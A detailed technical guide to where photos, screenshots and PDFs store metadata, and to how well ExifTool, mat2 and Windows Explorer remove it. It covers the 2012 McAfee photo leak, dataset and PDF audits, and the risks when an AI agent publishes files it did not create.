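# Metadata stripping tools and the data they miss

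## What a photo, screenshot or video file carries besides the picture

Image metadata is information in an image file that describes the picture, its maker or its history, and that programs don't need to display the picture. Cameras and phones write most of it automatically, including the date, the device, the exposure settings and, if location services are on, the GPS position. Editing software and press agencies add captions, names and copyright notices. Cameras write their metadata in a block called EXIF (exchangeable image file format), where each named value, such as GPSLatitude, is called a tag. Screenshots and videos carry comparable data in other file structures. Metadata stripping tools remove this data before someone shares a file, and how well they work depends largely on where in the file the data is stored.

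In a well-known leak on 3 December 2012, Vice magazine published a photograph that revealed where John McAfee was hiding. Police in Belize wanted to question McAfee, founder of the anti-virus company that bears his name, about the shooting of a neighbour. An editor and a photographer from Vice had joined him, and the magazine boasted in the headline that its staff were with him. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the photograph came from an iPhone, which had embedded coordinates that led to a hotel swimming pool in Izabal, Guatemala. John Bambenek, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, ran the picture through ExifTool, a free program for reading and writing metadata, and found the camera's make and model as well as the position. Vice replaced the photograph with a copy that had no coordinates, but too late to help, and Guatemalan police arrested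 McAfee on 5 December.

McAfee first claimed that he had falsified the coordinates, then admitted being in Guatemala, New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported. The coordinates were correct, but he could have falsified them, because anyone with ExifTool can write any latitude into a photograph. A GPS tag alone therefore does not prove where the photographer stood.

### A JPEG from first byte to last

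A JPEG file is a chain of segments. Each segment starts with a two-byte marker whose first byte is FF in hexadecimal notation, and in most segments a two-byte length comes next, so that a program can jump over anything it does not understand. JEITA (2019), the Japanese electronics industry association that maintains the EXIF standard together with the camera makers' association CIPA, sets out the order in edition 2.32 of the standard. With the other common metadata segments filled in, a photograph from a phone or an editing program looks roughly like this:

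| Bytes | Segment | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| FF D8 | SOI, start of image | nothing; it opens the file |
| FF E1 | APP1 | the EXIF block; XMP in a further APP1 segment |
| FF E2 | APP2 | colour profile; index of further images; preview image |
| FF ED | APP13 | IPTC fields |
| FF FE | COM | a free-text comment |
| FF DB, FF C4, FF C0 | tables and frame header | what a decoder needs: quantization, Huffman codes, dimensions |
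| FF DA | SOS, start of scan | the compressed picture follows |
| FF D9 | EOI, end of image | nothing; the picture formally ends here |

Any vendor can use the APP segments, which are numbered 0 to 15. Several vendors may use the same number, so the segments often begin with an identifying string, according to *The Metadata in JPEG files* from Exiv2, an open-source metadata library. EXIF and XMP, for example, share APP1. The EXIF segment opens with the letters "Exif" and two zero bytes, and the XMP segment opens with a different string. A program that deletes the first APP1 segment it finds and then stops may therefore leave the other in place.

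XMP is an XML-based metadata format that editing software uses, and it can repeat what EXIF holds, including the GPS position. IPTC fields, named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, hold the caption, creator, credit and copyright lines that newspapers and photo agencies rely on. According to the IPTC, these fields come in an older binary form and a newer one inside XMP, so a photographer's name can be in APP13, in XMP and in EXIF's Artist tag at once. The colour profile tells software how to turn the numbers in the file into colours on a particular screen or printer. A picture without its profile still opens but may look wrong, so it is debatable whether the profile counts as "not needed to draw the picture", and tools differ on it.

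A JPEG segment's length field has two bytes, which caps the segment at 64 kilobytes. Larger blocks of data have to be split across several segments, and a removal tool has to find all of them. According to Exiv2, the IPTC block, for example, may span more than one APP13 segment.

The other rule is for programs that edit photographs. JEITA recommends that they keep APP segments they cannot interpret, in case the contents are necessary. This is sensible for compatibility, but it means that an editor follows the recommendation when it crops a photograph and saves it with an unknown vendor block still inside, which is a risk to privacy. In the same standard, JEITA also instructs programs that read photographs to skip unknown data after the end marker. This data, called a trailer, is copied along with the file, although ordinary viewers don't show it.

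Other formats are also made of labelled blocks that a program can skip. These blocks are called segments in JPEG, chunks in PNG, the usual format for screenshots, and boxes in HEIC photos and MP4 videos. Any such file structure that holds the picture data and metadata together is called a container.

### EXIF's directories and offsets

The EXIF data inside an APP1 segment is a small file that uses the structure of TIFF, an older image format. It starts with an eight-byte header that gives the byte order ("II" if the low byte of each number comes first, "MM" if the high byte does), then the fixed number 42, then the location of the first directory. Each directory consists of a two-byte count of its entries, the twelve-byte entries themselves, and a four-byte pointer to the next directory, which is zero if there is none.

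Each entry has four parts: the number of the tag, the type of the data, the count of values, and a last field that holds either the value or an offset, meaning the distance from the start of the TIFF header to the place where the value is. The rule for choosing between them is strict. If the value fits into four bytes, it goes into the entry; otherwise the entry holds an offset. Here are two entries in "MM" order, one of each sort:

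| Part of the entry | Bytes | Orientation | DateTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0–1 | 01 12 (tag 274) | 01 32 (tag 306) |
| Type | 2–3 | 00 03 (16-bit integer) | 00 02 (text) |
| Count | 4–7 | 00 00 00 01 (one value) | 00 00 00 14 (20 characters) |
| Value or offset | 8–11 | 00 06 00 00 (the value 6: turn clockwise by 90 degrees) | 00 00 00 C4 (offset 196) |

The orientation value fits inside its twelve-byte entry. The date is twenty characters long, too long for its own entry, so it is stored separately, 196 bytes from the start of the TIFF header. In a JPEG with EXIF in the usual place, that header starts at byte 12, counting from zero, so the date starts at byte 208.

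Reading a GPS position takes more steps. The first directory has an entry with tag number 34853, which gives the offset of a separate GPS directory. Latitude is stored there as three fractions, for degrees, minutes and seconds. The fractions take eight bytes each, and the total of 24 is too many to fit in the latitude entry, so it again holds only an offset. To print the latitude in the Vice photograph, ExifTool had to go from the header to the first directory, then to the GPS directory, and then to the numbers.

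The *TIFF 6.0 Specification* requires the entries of a directory to be in ascending order of tag number but lets their values appear in any order in the file, so a camera need not store an entry and its value together. If a program deletes only the twelve-byte entry for latitude, or only the pointer to the GPS directory, the twenty-four bytes with the coordinates stay in the file until something overwrites them or rewrites the block without them. Metadata readers that follow the pointers will then report no position, but a search through the raw bytes could still find one.

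Moving data is risky too. If a program shortens the EXIF block, everything after the cut shifts, and each offset that points past the cut needs correcting. A program can correct only the offsets it recognises. The maker note, a block inside EXIF whose layout each camera manufacturer chooses and mostly does not publish, may contain offsets of its own, and an editor that shifts the block without understanding it can leave those pointing at the wrong bytes. (The pointer at the end of the first directory leads to a second one, where cameras usually put a thumbnail.)

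The 2002 and 2019 editions of JEITA's standard describe the twelve-byte entry in the same terms, but the list of tags has grown. JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024), the corrected text of Exif 3.0, records that the 2016 edition added tags for time zones, temperature, humidity, air pressure, water depth and acceleration. The 2023 edition added separate tags for the photographer, the person who edited the image, the camera's firmware and the editing software. Exif 3.1 added seven more tags in January 2026. A tool that removes only the tags on a fixed list of sensitive ones, drawn up in 2022, would leave the new photographer tag in the file.

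### What people mean by metadata

In ordinary use the word covers four different things, and a tool that deals with one of them may leave the rest alone.

Embedded tags, or metadata in the narrow sense, are the EXIF, XMP and IPTC values described above and their equivalents in PNG, HEIC and video files. ExifTool and similar programs list them by name, which makes them the easiest to inspect.

A file can also contain other images, most commonly a thumbnail. If an editing program crops the main picture without updating the thumbnail, the thumbnail may still show what the user cut away. Exif 3.0 also defines an optional "Original Preservation Image", which lets a file keep the photograph as the camera first took it, even after later processing. This is useful to photographers, but it can expose a face that someone has blurred in the main picture. A list of the file's tags may give only the length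 of such an image in bytes, without describing what it shows.

The computer's file system stores a file's name, its creation and modification dates and, on many systems, its owner's account outside the file's own bytes. A screenshot's name often consists of the date and time it was taken, and people rename files after clients, patients and projects. A program that removes all the metadata inside a file may still save the result under the old name, and an upload normally sends the name along with the contents.

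The pixels can also reveal information, such as a street sign, a face reflected in a window, or an e-mail address in the corner of a screenshot. This is often the main exposure in screenshots, which seldom have GPS coordinates but show every open tab. Removing metadata leaves the pixels unchanged, so a person or a program has to check the image itself.

Tools remove metadata in three basic ways. In-place deletion removes the metadata and leaves the compressed picture data unchanged. Re-encoding decodes the file to pixels and writes a new file from them. Remuxing copies compressed video and audio into a new container without decoding them. Re-encoding is often the most thorough, but the program that writes the new file may copy the old tags into it or add its own.

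### Files that an agent did not create

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as uploading or publishing files. Egress is the movement of a file out of the agent's environment to another person, a service or a public page. Vice's staff knew which country they were in and still published the coordinates. An agent usually has less information than they did. A user might ask it to post the pictures in a folder or attach a screenshot to a bug report. The agent didn't take these pictures, so it can't remember whether the photographer was at home or whether a colleague cropped something out.

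A vision model typically receives pixels that other software has already decoded and often resized, so it doesn't receive the GPS coordinates stored in a photo's EXIF block. An agent can find them only by running a metadata reader that supports the file's format on the file itself. Without that step, an agent can describe the photo accurately, find nothing private in it, and publish a file that reveals the owner's address.

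The best available count of how often files in circulation carry such data comes from Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025). In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, they audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs for training AI models. CommonPool's curators took the image addresses from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. They distribute the addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. In April 2025 the auditors downloaded the small version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million pairs. About 10 million images remained after 21.4% of the links failed. The download script extracts EXIF tags from every image.

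About 102,000 images, roughly 1% of those downloaded, had a non-empty GPSInfo tag, the entry that leads to the GPS directory. The script had garbled the tag's contents, so Hong and colleagues drew a random 5,000 of these images and extracted the tags again. They found a precise latitude and longitude in 28.6% of this sample. If that share holds for all 102,000, about 29,000 images had a precise position, or about 0.3% of all those downloaded. Because a GPS directory can exist without any coordinates, a checker that only tests for the directory will raise many false alarms.

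About 6% of the precisely located images also have a full name in EXIF tags such as Artist and CameraOwnerName, though some entries in those tags turned out to be companies or photography studios. The paper gives the share as 6.1% in a summary sentence and about 5.9% in the text below it. Both figures are based on the subsample's roughly 1,430 images with a precise position, so they differ by two or three pictures. Sampling error is several times larger than that, so the data don't support a more precise figure than "about 6%". In the small version of the dataset, that corresponds to roughly 1,700 or 1,800 images.

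These rates do not apply to the files on a user's own phone or laptop, where an agent is likely to find its material. The images in CommonPool had already been on websites, and many sites remove metadata at upload. Photos straight from a camera have not had their metadata removed, so the share with a location is probably much higher, at least for owners who leave location services on. The audit also found a lot of personal information that removing metadata would not have removed. Hong and colleagues found legible credit cards, passports and driving licences in the pictures themselves, and estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people whom they could match to a public online profile or news report.

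## Deleting metadata in place with ExifTool

ExifTool, the program Bambenek used to read the coordinates in the Vice photograph, can also delete them. Its author, Phil Harvey, still updates it, and the version on its website is 13.59, dated 27 May 2026. The usual deletion command is `exiftool -all= photo.jpg`. An equals sign assigns a value to a tag, so `-comment=wow` writes "wow" into the comment. If nothing follows the equals sign, ExifTool deletes the tag, and `all` stands for every tag it can delete.

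### From the old file to the new one

ExifTool goes through the segments of a JPEG in order and writes a new file without the ones that hold metadata, mainly APP1 (EXIF and XMP), APP13 (IPTC) and the free-text comment. It also removes the colour profile in APP2. It copies the tables that a decoder needs, then the compressed picture. It never decodes the picture, so the picture loses no quality, and Harvey calls such edits "lossless" in ExifTool's FAQ.

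When ExifTool deletes a block, it deletes everything inside it. For EXIF, that includes the GPS directory, the second directory with its thumbnail, and the maker note. The command therefore doesn't depend on a list of sensitive tags, and it removes the 2023 photographer tag with the rest of the block. It also removes APP segments that ExifTool doesn't recognise. In *Removing metadata*, a thread on ExifTool's forum, Neal Krawetz (2024) wrote that he expected `-all=` to remove every unnecessary or unknown APP segment from a JPEG, and Harvey replied that it already did.

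"In place" refers to the picture data, which ExifTool leaves unchanged. It still writes a new file, even if the user changes only one letter in a caption. Harvey gives three reasons in the FAQ. First, overwriting a value works only if the new value is the same length, so he would need a second algorithm for that special case. Second, some formats would let him append changes at the end, but metadata should come at the start for programs that stream the file. Third, ExifTool can read its input through a pipe from another program, and it cannot jump back to earlier data in a pipe.

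By default, ExifTool keeps the original file next to the new one and adds `_original` to its name. After `exiftool -all= photo.jpg`, the folder contains a clean `photo.jpg` and a `photo.jpg_original` that still has the GPS coordinates. This backup is a sensible precaution for a photographer, but an agent that cleans a folder and then uploads all of it will leak the original metadata. The option `-overwrite_original` prevents the backup, and `-delete_original` removes backups from earlier runs.

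ExifTool sets the file system's modification date to the current time whenever it changes a tag inside the file. This helps someone who wants to hide when a picture was taken, as long as they don't use the `-P` option, which preserves the old date. The file's name stays the same.

Deleting one group of metadata can leave the same information in another. In the forum post *EXIF tool cannot remove some non-system metadata?*, jsx97 (2024) described a JPEG from Photo Booth, Apple's webcam program, that contained the keyword "Photo Booth". The command `-EXIF:all=` left the keyword in place because it was in an IPTC field. After `-IPTC:all=`, the Mac's information window still showed it because XMP held a second copy. Both commands worked as intended. ExifTool reported "1 image files updated" after the first, but that message confirms only that it wrote a file, not which metadata remains.

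### What ExifTool keeps on purpose

When deleting a JPEG's metadata, ExifTool deliberately leaves one segment in place, the APP14 segment that Adobe's software writes. Most JPEG encoders convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels before compression, and the Adobe segment records which conversion the encoder used. Without that record, a decoder has to assume a conversion, and the wrong one produces false colours.

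smashed_penguin (2023), in *Remove all metadata*, a thread about version 12.68, asked why "all" did not mean all. Harvey answered that the block contains image-related data and is not metadata. Another regular on the forum, StarGeek, added that nothing in it could identify a picture's origin. Six weeks later smashed_penguin objected, recalling a series of images with an artist's name or a date in that block. Harvey thought this was a mistake, since ExifTool extracts no such data from APP14, and the thread ends with StarGeek asking for an example. Nobody has shown a leak there, then. But any program can write any bytes into an APP14 segment, so Harvey's answer covers the block as Adobe's software writes it and cannot vouch for every file. Users who would rather risk the colours can add `-Adobe:all=`.

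TIFF files need a larger exception. The first EXIF directory, which ExifTool calls IFD0, only describes the picture in a JPEG, but in a TIFF it also holds the main image, so deleting it would destroy the file. When a user deletes the EXIF data from a TIFF, ExifTool therefore removes only a subdirectory called ExifIFD and leaves IFD0, including any camera model, artist or date in it. The user has to delete those tags by name or with the shortcut `-CommonIFD0=`. In adayzdone's 2017 thread *Delete metadata*, a forum member gives `exiftool -all= -CommonIFD0= -Adobe:All=` as his standard command for this reason, although he says he can't remember why he included the Adobe part.

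Many RAW formats, in which cameras save unprocessed sensor data, build on TIFF, and ExifTool protects their IFD0 in the same way. But it deletes the subdirectory containing the maker note, and RAW converters often need values from that note to render the picture. ExifTool's documentation warns users not to run `-all=` on RAW files other than DNG, Adobe's openly documented RAW format. The command can leave the owner's name in a RAW file and also make the picture unusable. It is safer to export a JPEG and clean that.

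### The FAQ's command, argument by argument

Harvey recommends a longer command in the FAQ for deleting metadata "safely" from the JPEGs in a folder:

`exiftool -ext jpg -all= --icc_profile:all -tagsfromfile @ -colorspacetags DIR`

| Argument | What it does |
|---|---|
| `-ext jpg` | limits the work to files whose names end in .jpg |
| `-all=` | deletes all metadata that ExifTool can delete |
| `--icc_profile:all` | exempts the colour profile; the double hyphen means "except" |
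| `-tagsfromfile @` | starts copying tags; `@` stands for the file that ExifTool is processing |
| `-colorspacetags` | names the tags to copy: a shortcut for those that define the colour space |
| `DIR` | the folder |

The command saves colour data in two ways because the double hyphen can't protect all of it. The double hyphen can exempt a whole group, such as the ICC (International Color Consortium) profile, from a general deletion, but it can't exempt one tag inside a group that ExifTool deletes as a block. Some cameras embed no profile and record the colour space only in EXIF tags. To keep those tags, ExifTool has to delete the EXIF block and then copy them back.

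ExifTool can delete a tag and copy it back from the same file in one command because it collects all the instructions first and always copies from the file's original values, whatever the earlier arguments did. The order of the arguments still affects the result. `-all= -comment='lonely'` produces a file with one comment, but reversing the two arguments produces a file with none.

Unique Photo's *How can I remove JPEG metadata without stripping the ICC color profile?* (2014), a copy of a question and answer from Photography Stack Exchange, lists ColorSpace, Gamma, InteropIndex and the ICC profile as the tags the shortcut covers. By that list, the shortcut and the exemption both protect the profile, and the answer recommends a shorter command without the exemption. Either command should work.

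The cleaned file may again contain a small EXIF block. ColorSpace belongs to EXIF, and the standard makes certain other tags mandatory wherever an EXIF block exists, so ExifTool adds those with default values. A checker that flags any EXIF block will therefore flag a file cleaned as ExifTool's FAQ recommends. According to ExifTool's *Writing Meta Information*, version 12.71 added a setting, NoMandatory, that turns the extra tags off. Versions 13.23 and later also treat the tags that Exif 3.0 removed from the mandatory list as optional. The same command can therefore produce slightly different files in different versions.

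When an agent runs the command on a mixed folder with `-ext jpg`, ExifTool skips PNG screenshots, HEIC photos and videos. It also doesn't open subfolders unless the command includes `-r`. The skipped files keep all their metadata, and the command still ends normally.

The FAQ also contains a similar-looking command for repairing a damaged EXIF block. `exiftool -all= -tagsfromfile @ -all:all -unsafe -icc_profile bad.jpg` deletes the metadata and then copies back every tag that ExifTool can read and write, normally including the GPS position. A person or an agent that searches for "exiftool -all=" and copies this command by mistake will usually leave the location in the file.

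### How deletion changes the picture on the screen

Deleting metadata with `-all=` leaves the compressed image data unchanged, but the image can look different afterward because viewers use some metadata to display it.

Deleting the Photo Booth file's metadata with `-all=` left the pixel values unchanged, but the Mac then interpreted them as sRGB, a common standard colour space. The Mac's information window showed the colour profile as "Color LCD" before the deletion and "sRGB IEC61966-2.1" afterwards, and ExifTool warned that the colours might be affected. On many pictures the shift is hard to see. It matters more for a product photograph, or for a picture from a camera set to a wide range of colours, which typically looks dull when software treats it as sRGB.

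Keeping the profile also has a small drawback, because its name can reveal something about where the picture came from. "Color LCD" is the name of a display profile, and it suggests a computer with a built-in screen, probably a Mac. A standard profile such as sRGB reveals almost nothing, since so many files have it. Someone who needs strict anonymity should check the profile's name before keeping it.

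Deleting the Orientation tag causes a more obvious problem. When someone holds a phone upright, the camera may store the picture on its side and set this tag so that viewers turn it upright. The tag is in IFD0, so `-all=` deletes it along with the rest of the EXIF block, and viewers then show the picture on its side. The FAQ's command has the same effect, because the colour-space shortcut doesn't include Orientation.

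Adding `-orientation` after `-colorspacetags` fixes this by copying the Orientation tag back too. The tag reveals only how the camera was turned. Another option is to rotate the pixels before deleting the tag, but that usually means re-encoding the picture. Comparing the compressed data before and after will not catch the problem, because the data is identical. Someone has to look at the picture in a viewer or compare the Orientation tag in the old and new files.

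### Deleting a tag and deleting its bytes

A program can delete an EXIF entry but leave its value in the file, as with the latitude entry described earlier. ExifTool avoids this as a side effect of rewriting the file. The EXIF standard permits blocks of data that no directory refers to, and some cameras leave large ones, mostly filled with zeros. ExifTool doesn't copy these blocks when it rewrites an image, so files sometimes shrink after a trivial edit. With `-all=`, ExifTool removes the whole EXIF segment from a JPEG, so the problem hardly arises.

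Windows Explorer has a deletion feature that worked the other way, a link called "Remove Properties and Personal Information" in a picture's Properties window. The security researcher Didier Stevens (2022), in *Windows Explorer*, tested it on a sample photograph, Canon_40D.jpg, whose EXIF data named the camera's make and model. He had Explorer create a cleaned copy, then computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each segment of both files. Only the hashes for APP1, the EXIF segment, differed, so Explorer had changed only the EXIF data, as it should. But the segment was 2,476 bytes long in both files.

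The number of directory entries in the segment had dropped from eleven to eight. The Make, Model and Software entries were gone, and a metadata viewer no longer showed them, but their text was still in the same place. The Make entry, for example, had pointed to six bytes at offset 146, containing "Canon" and a closing zero. Explorer had deleted the pointer and left the six bytes. Stevens could read all three values with a utility that prints any readable text in a file. They showed that the camera was a Canon and that someone had finished the picture in GIMP, an image editor.

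Stevens got identical results on fully updated Windows 10 and Windows 11 machines. On Windows 7 the cleaned file was different, but the flaw was the same. The test covers one photograph and three text tags. He doesn't report on GPS coordinates, which EXIF also stores at an offset. If Explorer treats them the same way, they would be harder to notice than the word "Canon" because they are binary numbers, which a text search would miss.

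Stevens informed Microsoft, but no announcement of a fix is known. The best later evidence comes from Digital Confidence, which sells a competing program. Its page *Remove Properties and Personal Information* describes the feature in Windows 11 as of July 2025. The page doesn't repeat the test on JPEG text values, but it reports that for TIFF files Explorer only hides the EXIF data from viewers, and that a hex editor, which shows a file's raw bytes, can still recover it. This claim closely resembles what Stevens found, which makes it more credible than a competitor's word alone. It doesn't settle whether Microsoft has fixed the JPEG case, and the cautious assumption is that it hasn't. In the Microsoft support thread *Remove Properties function fails on removing location info on photos*, a user reported in 2014 that a different fault had been fixed, and that Windows 8.1 could finally delete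 GPS tags which had previously produced an error message.

According to Digital Confidence, the feature also covers few tags. It can remove 28 properties from a JPEG, but it leaves the thumbnail and the serial numbers of the camera and lens. It removes only the date taken from a PNG. If it doesn't support a format, it makes an identical copy without a warning, so the user may well believe that the copy is clean.

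Running `exiftool -all=` on a file that Explorer has already processed should remove the leftover text, because it deletes the whole EXIF segment. Deleting only the XMP with ExifTool should leave the text in place, because ExifTool does not edit the EXIF segment unless a command changes EXIF tags. To check a JPEG for leftovers, a user can run `exiftool -htmlDump a.jpg > out.html`, which produces a web page of the file's bytes with unused blocks in brown.

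### PDF files, where the deletion can be undone

ExifTool also accepts PDFs, which people often use to send photographs and screenshots. The same command, `exiftool -all= report.pdf`, leaves the old metadata in the file, even though ExifTool and ordinary PDF readers no longer show an author or creation date.

A PDF consists largely of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images. A cross-reference table near the end records where each object begins, and a short closing section gives the table's location and identifies the object that contains the document's title, author and dates. A program can change a PDF without altering the existing data by making an incremental update, which appends the changed objects, followed by a new cross-reference section and a new closing section. PDF readers start from the newest closing section and follow its references, so if an update replaces the object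 containing the author's name, they never reach the old version.

ExifTool edits PDFs only by appending changes, and Harvey (2025) states in *Image::ExifTool::WritePDF* that it does not modify existing data. The method is fast and lets users undo mistakes, because `exiftool -PDF-update:all= report.pdf` removes the appended part and restores the original document. Anyone who receives the file can run the same command, which ExifTool's *PDF Tags* lists as a potential security problem. In *Reveal old PDF metadata* (obetz, 2025), a forum member pointed out that ExifTool can undo only its own updates. This limit gives little protection, since a plain text search of the file may find the old values.

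To remove PDF metadata permanently, ExifTool's page recommends a second program, qpdf, with the command `qpdf --linearize in.pdf out.pdf`. Linearizing rearranges a PDF so that a browser can show the first page before the rest has arrived. To do this, qpdf writes a completely new file and leaves out objects that nothing refers to any longer, including the old author object. ExifTool has to run first to remove the reference to that object, because otherwise qpdf would keep the author's name. The old metadata is gone from `out.pdf` but remains in `in.pdf` and in ExifTool's `_original` backup.

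Supriya Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, measured how often this goes wrong in practice. They downloaded 39,664 PDF files from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries, with between 5 and about 6,000 files per agency. About 33% of the files contained the name of a person in their metadata, and 76% named the software that had produced them. The researchers sorted the files into four levels:

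| Level | State of the file | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full metadata | 16,199 (41%) |
| 1 | some metadata fields missing | 13,956 (35%) |
| 2 | no visible metadata | 6,196 (16%) |
| 3 | no metadata and no other hidden information found | 3,313 (8%) |

Adhatarao and Lauradoux counted the 9,509 files (24%) at levels 2 and 3 as sanitized. Of the level 2 files, 1,237 had gone through ExifTool, and they recovered the metadata from all of them with grep, a standard text-search program. They explain that ExifTool had removed the reference to the metadata object but left the object in the file, which matches ExifTool's own documentation. Evidently, nobody who cleaned these files had then run qpdf or an equivalent tool on them.

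The other 4,959 files at level 2 came from software that had written no metadata. The researchers found information in other objects in some of these files, such as the name of the software, but they don't report how many. Their main finding is that 65% of the sanitized files still contained sensitive information. That figure is the share of the 9,509 files that were at level 2, and it counts every one of them as a leak, so the narrower result about ExifTool is better supported.

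Agencies with expertise did no better than others. The US National Security Agency publishes guidance on cleaning PDFs, but 45 of the 82 files from its site had full metadata and none reached level 3. Only three of the 75 agencies cleaned most of their files to level 3. Scientists seem to care even less. Adhatarao and Lauradoux found one sanitized file among more than 500,000 papers from two research archives, the Cryptology ePrint Archive and HAL.

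A PDF can still reveal where a picture inside it came from after both ExifTool and qpdf have processed it. Adhatarao and Lauradoux observed that ExifTool cleans only the document's metadata and leaves comments, annotations and other hidden content in place. An embedded photograph can carry its own metadata, including where it was taken. In 1,814 of the files, the researchers also found the folder path of an inserted image or file, which can include the author's username. qpdf keeps these objects because the document still uses them, so photographs need cleaning before they are inserted.

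## Rebuilding the file from its pixels with mat2 and image libraries

A program that deletes metadata in place has to find it first and can leave some behind, as ExifTool can with TIFF and PDF files. Re-encoding avoids this search by creating a new file from the decoded pixels. A decoded 12-megapixel photograph is a grid of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and it has no field for a latitude or a photographer's name. The program copies none of the old file's metadata, whether it was in the 2023 photographer tag, an undocumented APP segment or a trailer.

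Rebuilding a file from its pixels removes the old metadata only if the encoder, the part of the program that writes the new file, receives only the pixels. Many image libraries keep the old EXIF block or colour profile in memory with the pixels, and some pass it to the encoder unless the user turns this off. Encoders can also add new metadata, such as the name of the software.

### A JPEG and a PNG in mat2

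mat2, the Metadata Anonymisation Toolkit 2, is a free program that Julien Voisin wrote with support from Tails, an operating system for anonymous internet use. It also cleans office documents, audio and video. The command `mat2 photo.jpg` leaves the original alone and writes the result to `photo.cleaned.jpg`. In version 0.14.0, the code in mat2's *images.py* cleans a JPEG with three calls to GdkPixbuf, an image library from the GNOME desktop project:

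| Step | Call | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Pixbuf.new_from_file` | decodes the JPEG into a pixel buffer |
| 2 | `Pixbuf.apply_embedded_orientation` | turns the pixels as the Orientation tag prescribes |
| 3 | `pixbuf.savev`, with two empty lists | encodes the pixels as a new JPEG |

The last call accepts options such as a compression quality or a colour profile. mat2 passes empty lists for both the option names and their values, so the encoder receives only the picture, and the GPS directory, thumbnail, maker note and XMP remain in the old file.

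The second step prevents the sideways pictures that `exiftool -all=` can produce. The changelog from the Linux distribution Debian (2025) lists this change under mat2 version 0.13.5, which Debian accepted in January 2025. Phone photographs cleaned with an older version may appear sideways. The changelog describes the change as keeping "orientation metadata", but in version 0.14.0 mat2 keeps the orientation by rotating the picture itself.

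mat2 also removes the colour profile without first converting the colours to sRGB, so they can shift as they do when ExifTool deletes the profile.

For a PNG, mat2 uses the drawing library Cairo to load the picture onto a surface, here a block of memory to draw on, and write the surface out as a new PNG. Text chunks, which may hold comments in screenshots and edited images, are not loaded onto the surface, so they are left out of the new file.

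A PNG can store colour values for fully transparent pixels, so text that someone "erases" from a screenshot in an editor may stay in the file, invisible but recoverable. ExifTool would leave this text in place, but Cairo removes it as a side effect of how it stores transparency. When Cairo loads the image, it multiplies every colour by its opacity, which sets the colour of fully transparent pixels to zero.

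mat2 decodes each picture once before cleaning and rejects the file if that fails. According to mat2's *Implementation notes*, it takes no measures against a change to the file between this check and the cleaning itself. That rarely matters to a person at a desk. An agent working in a folder that other programs write to should copy the file elsewhere first and clean the copy.

The cleaned copy's name, `photo.cleaned.jpg`, repeats the old name. mat2 also leaves the uncleaned original in the folder, which poses the same risk as ExifTool's `_original` backups. With `--inplace`, mat2 overwrites the original without keeping a backup.

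### Formats that mat2 does not re-encode

The same command does different things to different formats. mat2 0.14.0 treats them as follows:

| Format | What mat2 0.14.0 does |
|---|---|
| JPEG, TIFF, WebP | decodes with GdkPixbuf, turns upright, writes a new file |
| PNG | loads onto a Cairo surface, writes a new file |
| SVG | redraws as a vector drawing on a Cairo surface |
| GIF, HEIC | runs ExifTool to delete metadata in place |
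| PPM | deletes comment lines |

SVG files describe a drawing as shapes rather than pixels. mat2 interprets the shapes with another library and writes them out again with Cairo, which keeps the drawing sharp at any size and removes the old file's comments and editor data. mat2 passes Cairo the height before the width, the reverse of the order Cairo expects, so anyone who cleans a drawing that isn't square should check that none of it has been cut off.

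GIF is the exception that users are most likely to meet. For this format, mat2 uses ExifTool instead of re-encoding, probably because a GdkPixbuf buffer holds a single image and a GIF is often an animation. ExifTool keeps all the frames, but it removes only the metadata it recognises, a limitation that re-encoding was supposed to avoid. On the command line, mat2 doesn't indicate that it handles GIFs differently.

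mat2's code for PPM, a simple image format that people rarely share, looks faulty. It removes all spaces and line breaks from the lines it keeps. A text PPM needs them to separate its numbers, so the cleaned file is probably unreadable. This wouldn't leak anything, but an agent that checks only whether the metadata is gone would send the broken file.

Voisin released the next version, *mat2 0.15.0* (2026), on 4 August. It adds support for two newer photo formats, AVIF and JPEG XL, but it's unclear from the announcement whether mat2 re-encodes them or uses ExifTool. It now offers only the lightweight mode described below for HEIC files, because it can't remove their embedded colour profiles. The announcement lists no change for JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP or GIF, so those rows of the table probably still hold.

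Many computers will have an older version of mat2 for some time. Version 0.15.0 reached Debian's testing branch on 11 August 2026, according to Debian's *News for package mat2*. WebP support was new in *mat2 0.14.0*, released on 23 October 2025. The command `mat2 -v` prints the version, and `mat2 -l` lists the formats it supports.

The versions of GdkPixbuf and Cairo matter as well as the version of mat2, because those libraries do the decoding and encoding. Debian's *Accepted mat2 0.14.0-2 (source) into unstable* (2026) reports that the package maintainers added a patch in February to avoid two mat2 tests that fail when GdkPixbuf works with glycin, a newer image-loading library. The notice gives no cause, and the failures may have nothing to do with privacy, but the same version of mat2 can evidently behave differently on two systems.

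mat2 can also list a file's metadata without removing any. With the option `--show`, it has ExifTool read every tag, drops the ones on a fixed list for that format, such as the image's width, and prints what is left. If ExifTool doesn't recognise something, the list won't include it. The manual for mat2 0.15.0 warns users not to take an empty list as proof that a file is clean, and not to decide on that basis whether to clean it. An agent should follow the same rule and clean the file regardless.

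### Lightweight mode

Some users object to any change in their pictures and documents, so mat2 has a lightweight mode, `-L`, which its help text sums up as "remove SOME metadata". For images it runs ExifTool with a command that stands in mat2's *exiftool.py*. With file names filled in, the command is:

`exiftool -all= -adobe= -exif:all= -Time:All= -quiet -CommonIFD0= -o photo.cleaned.jpg photo.jpg`

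Most of this command also appears in the ExifTool forum's advice. Its additions include `-Time:All=`, which targets timestamps, and `-o`, which names a separate output file, so ExifTool makes no backup. mat2 uses this command for GIF in both modes.

According to the manual, lightweight mode won't modify a file's data. That is true of the compressed picture in an ordinary JPEG, but a phone photograph can still come out sideways, as it can with a plain `exiftool -all=`. Lightweight mode also deletes the Adobe segment, which `-all=` alone leaves in place, so the colours can change too. For most phone photographs, full mode is therefore safer for both appearance and privacy, even though it recompresses the picture.

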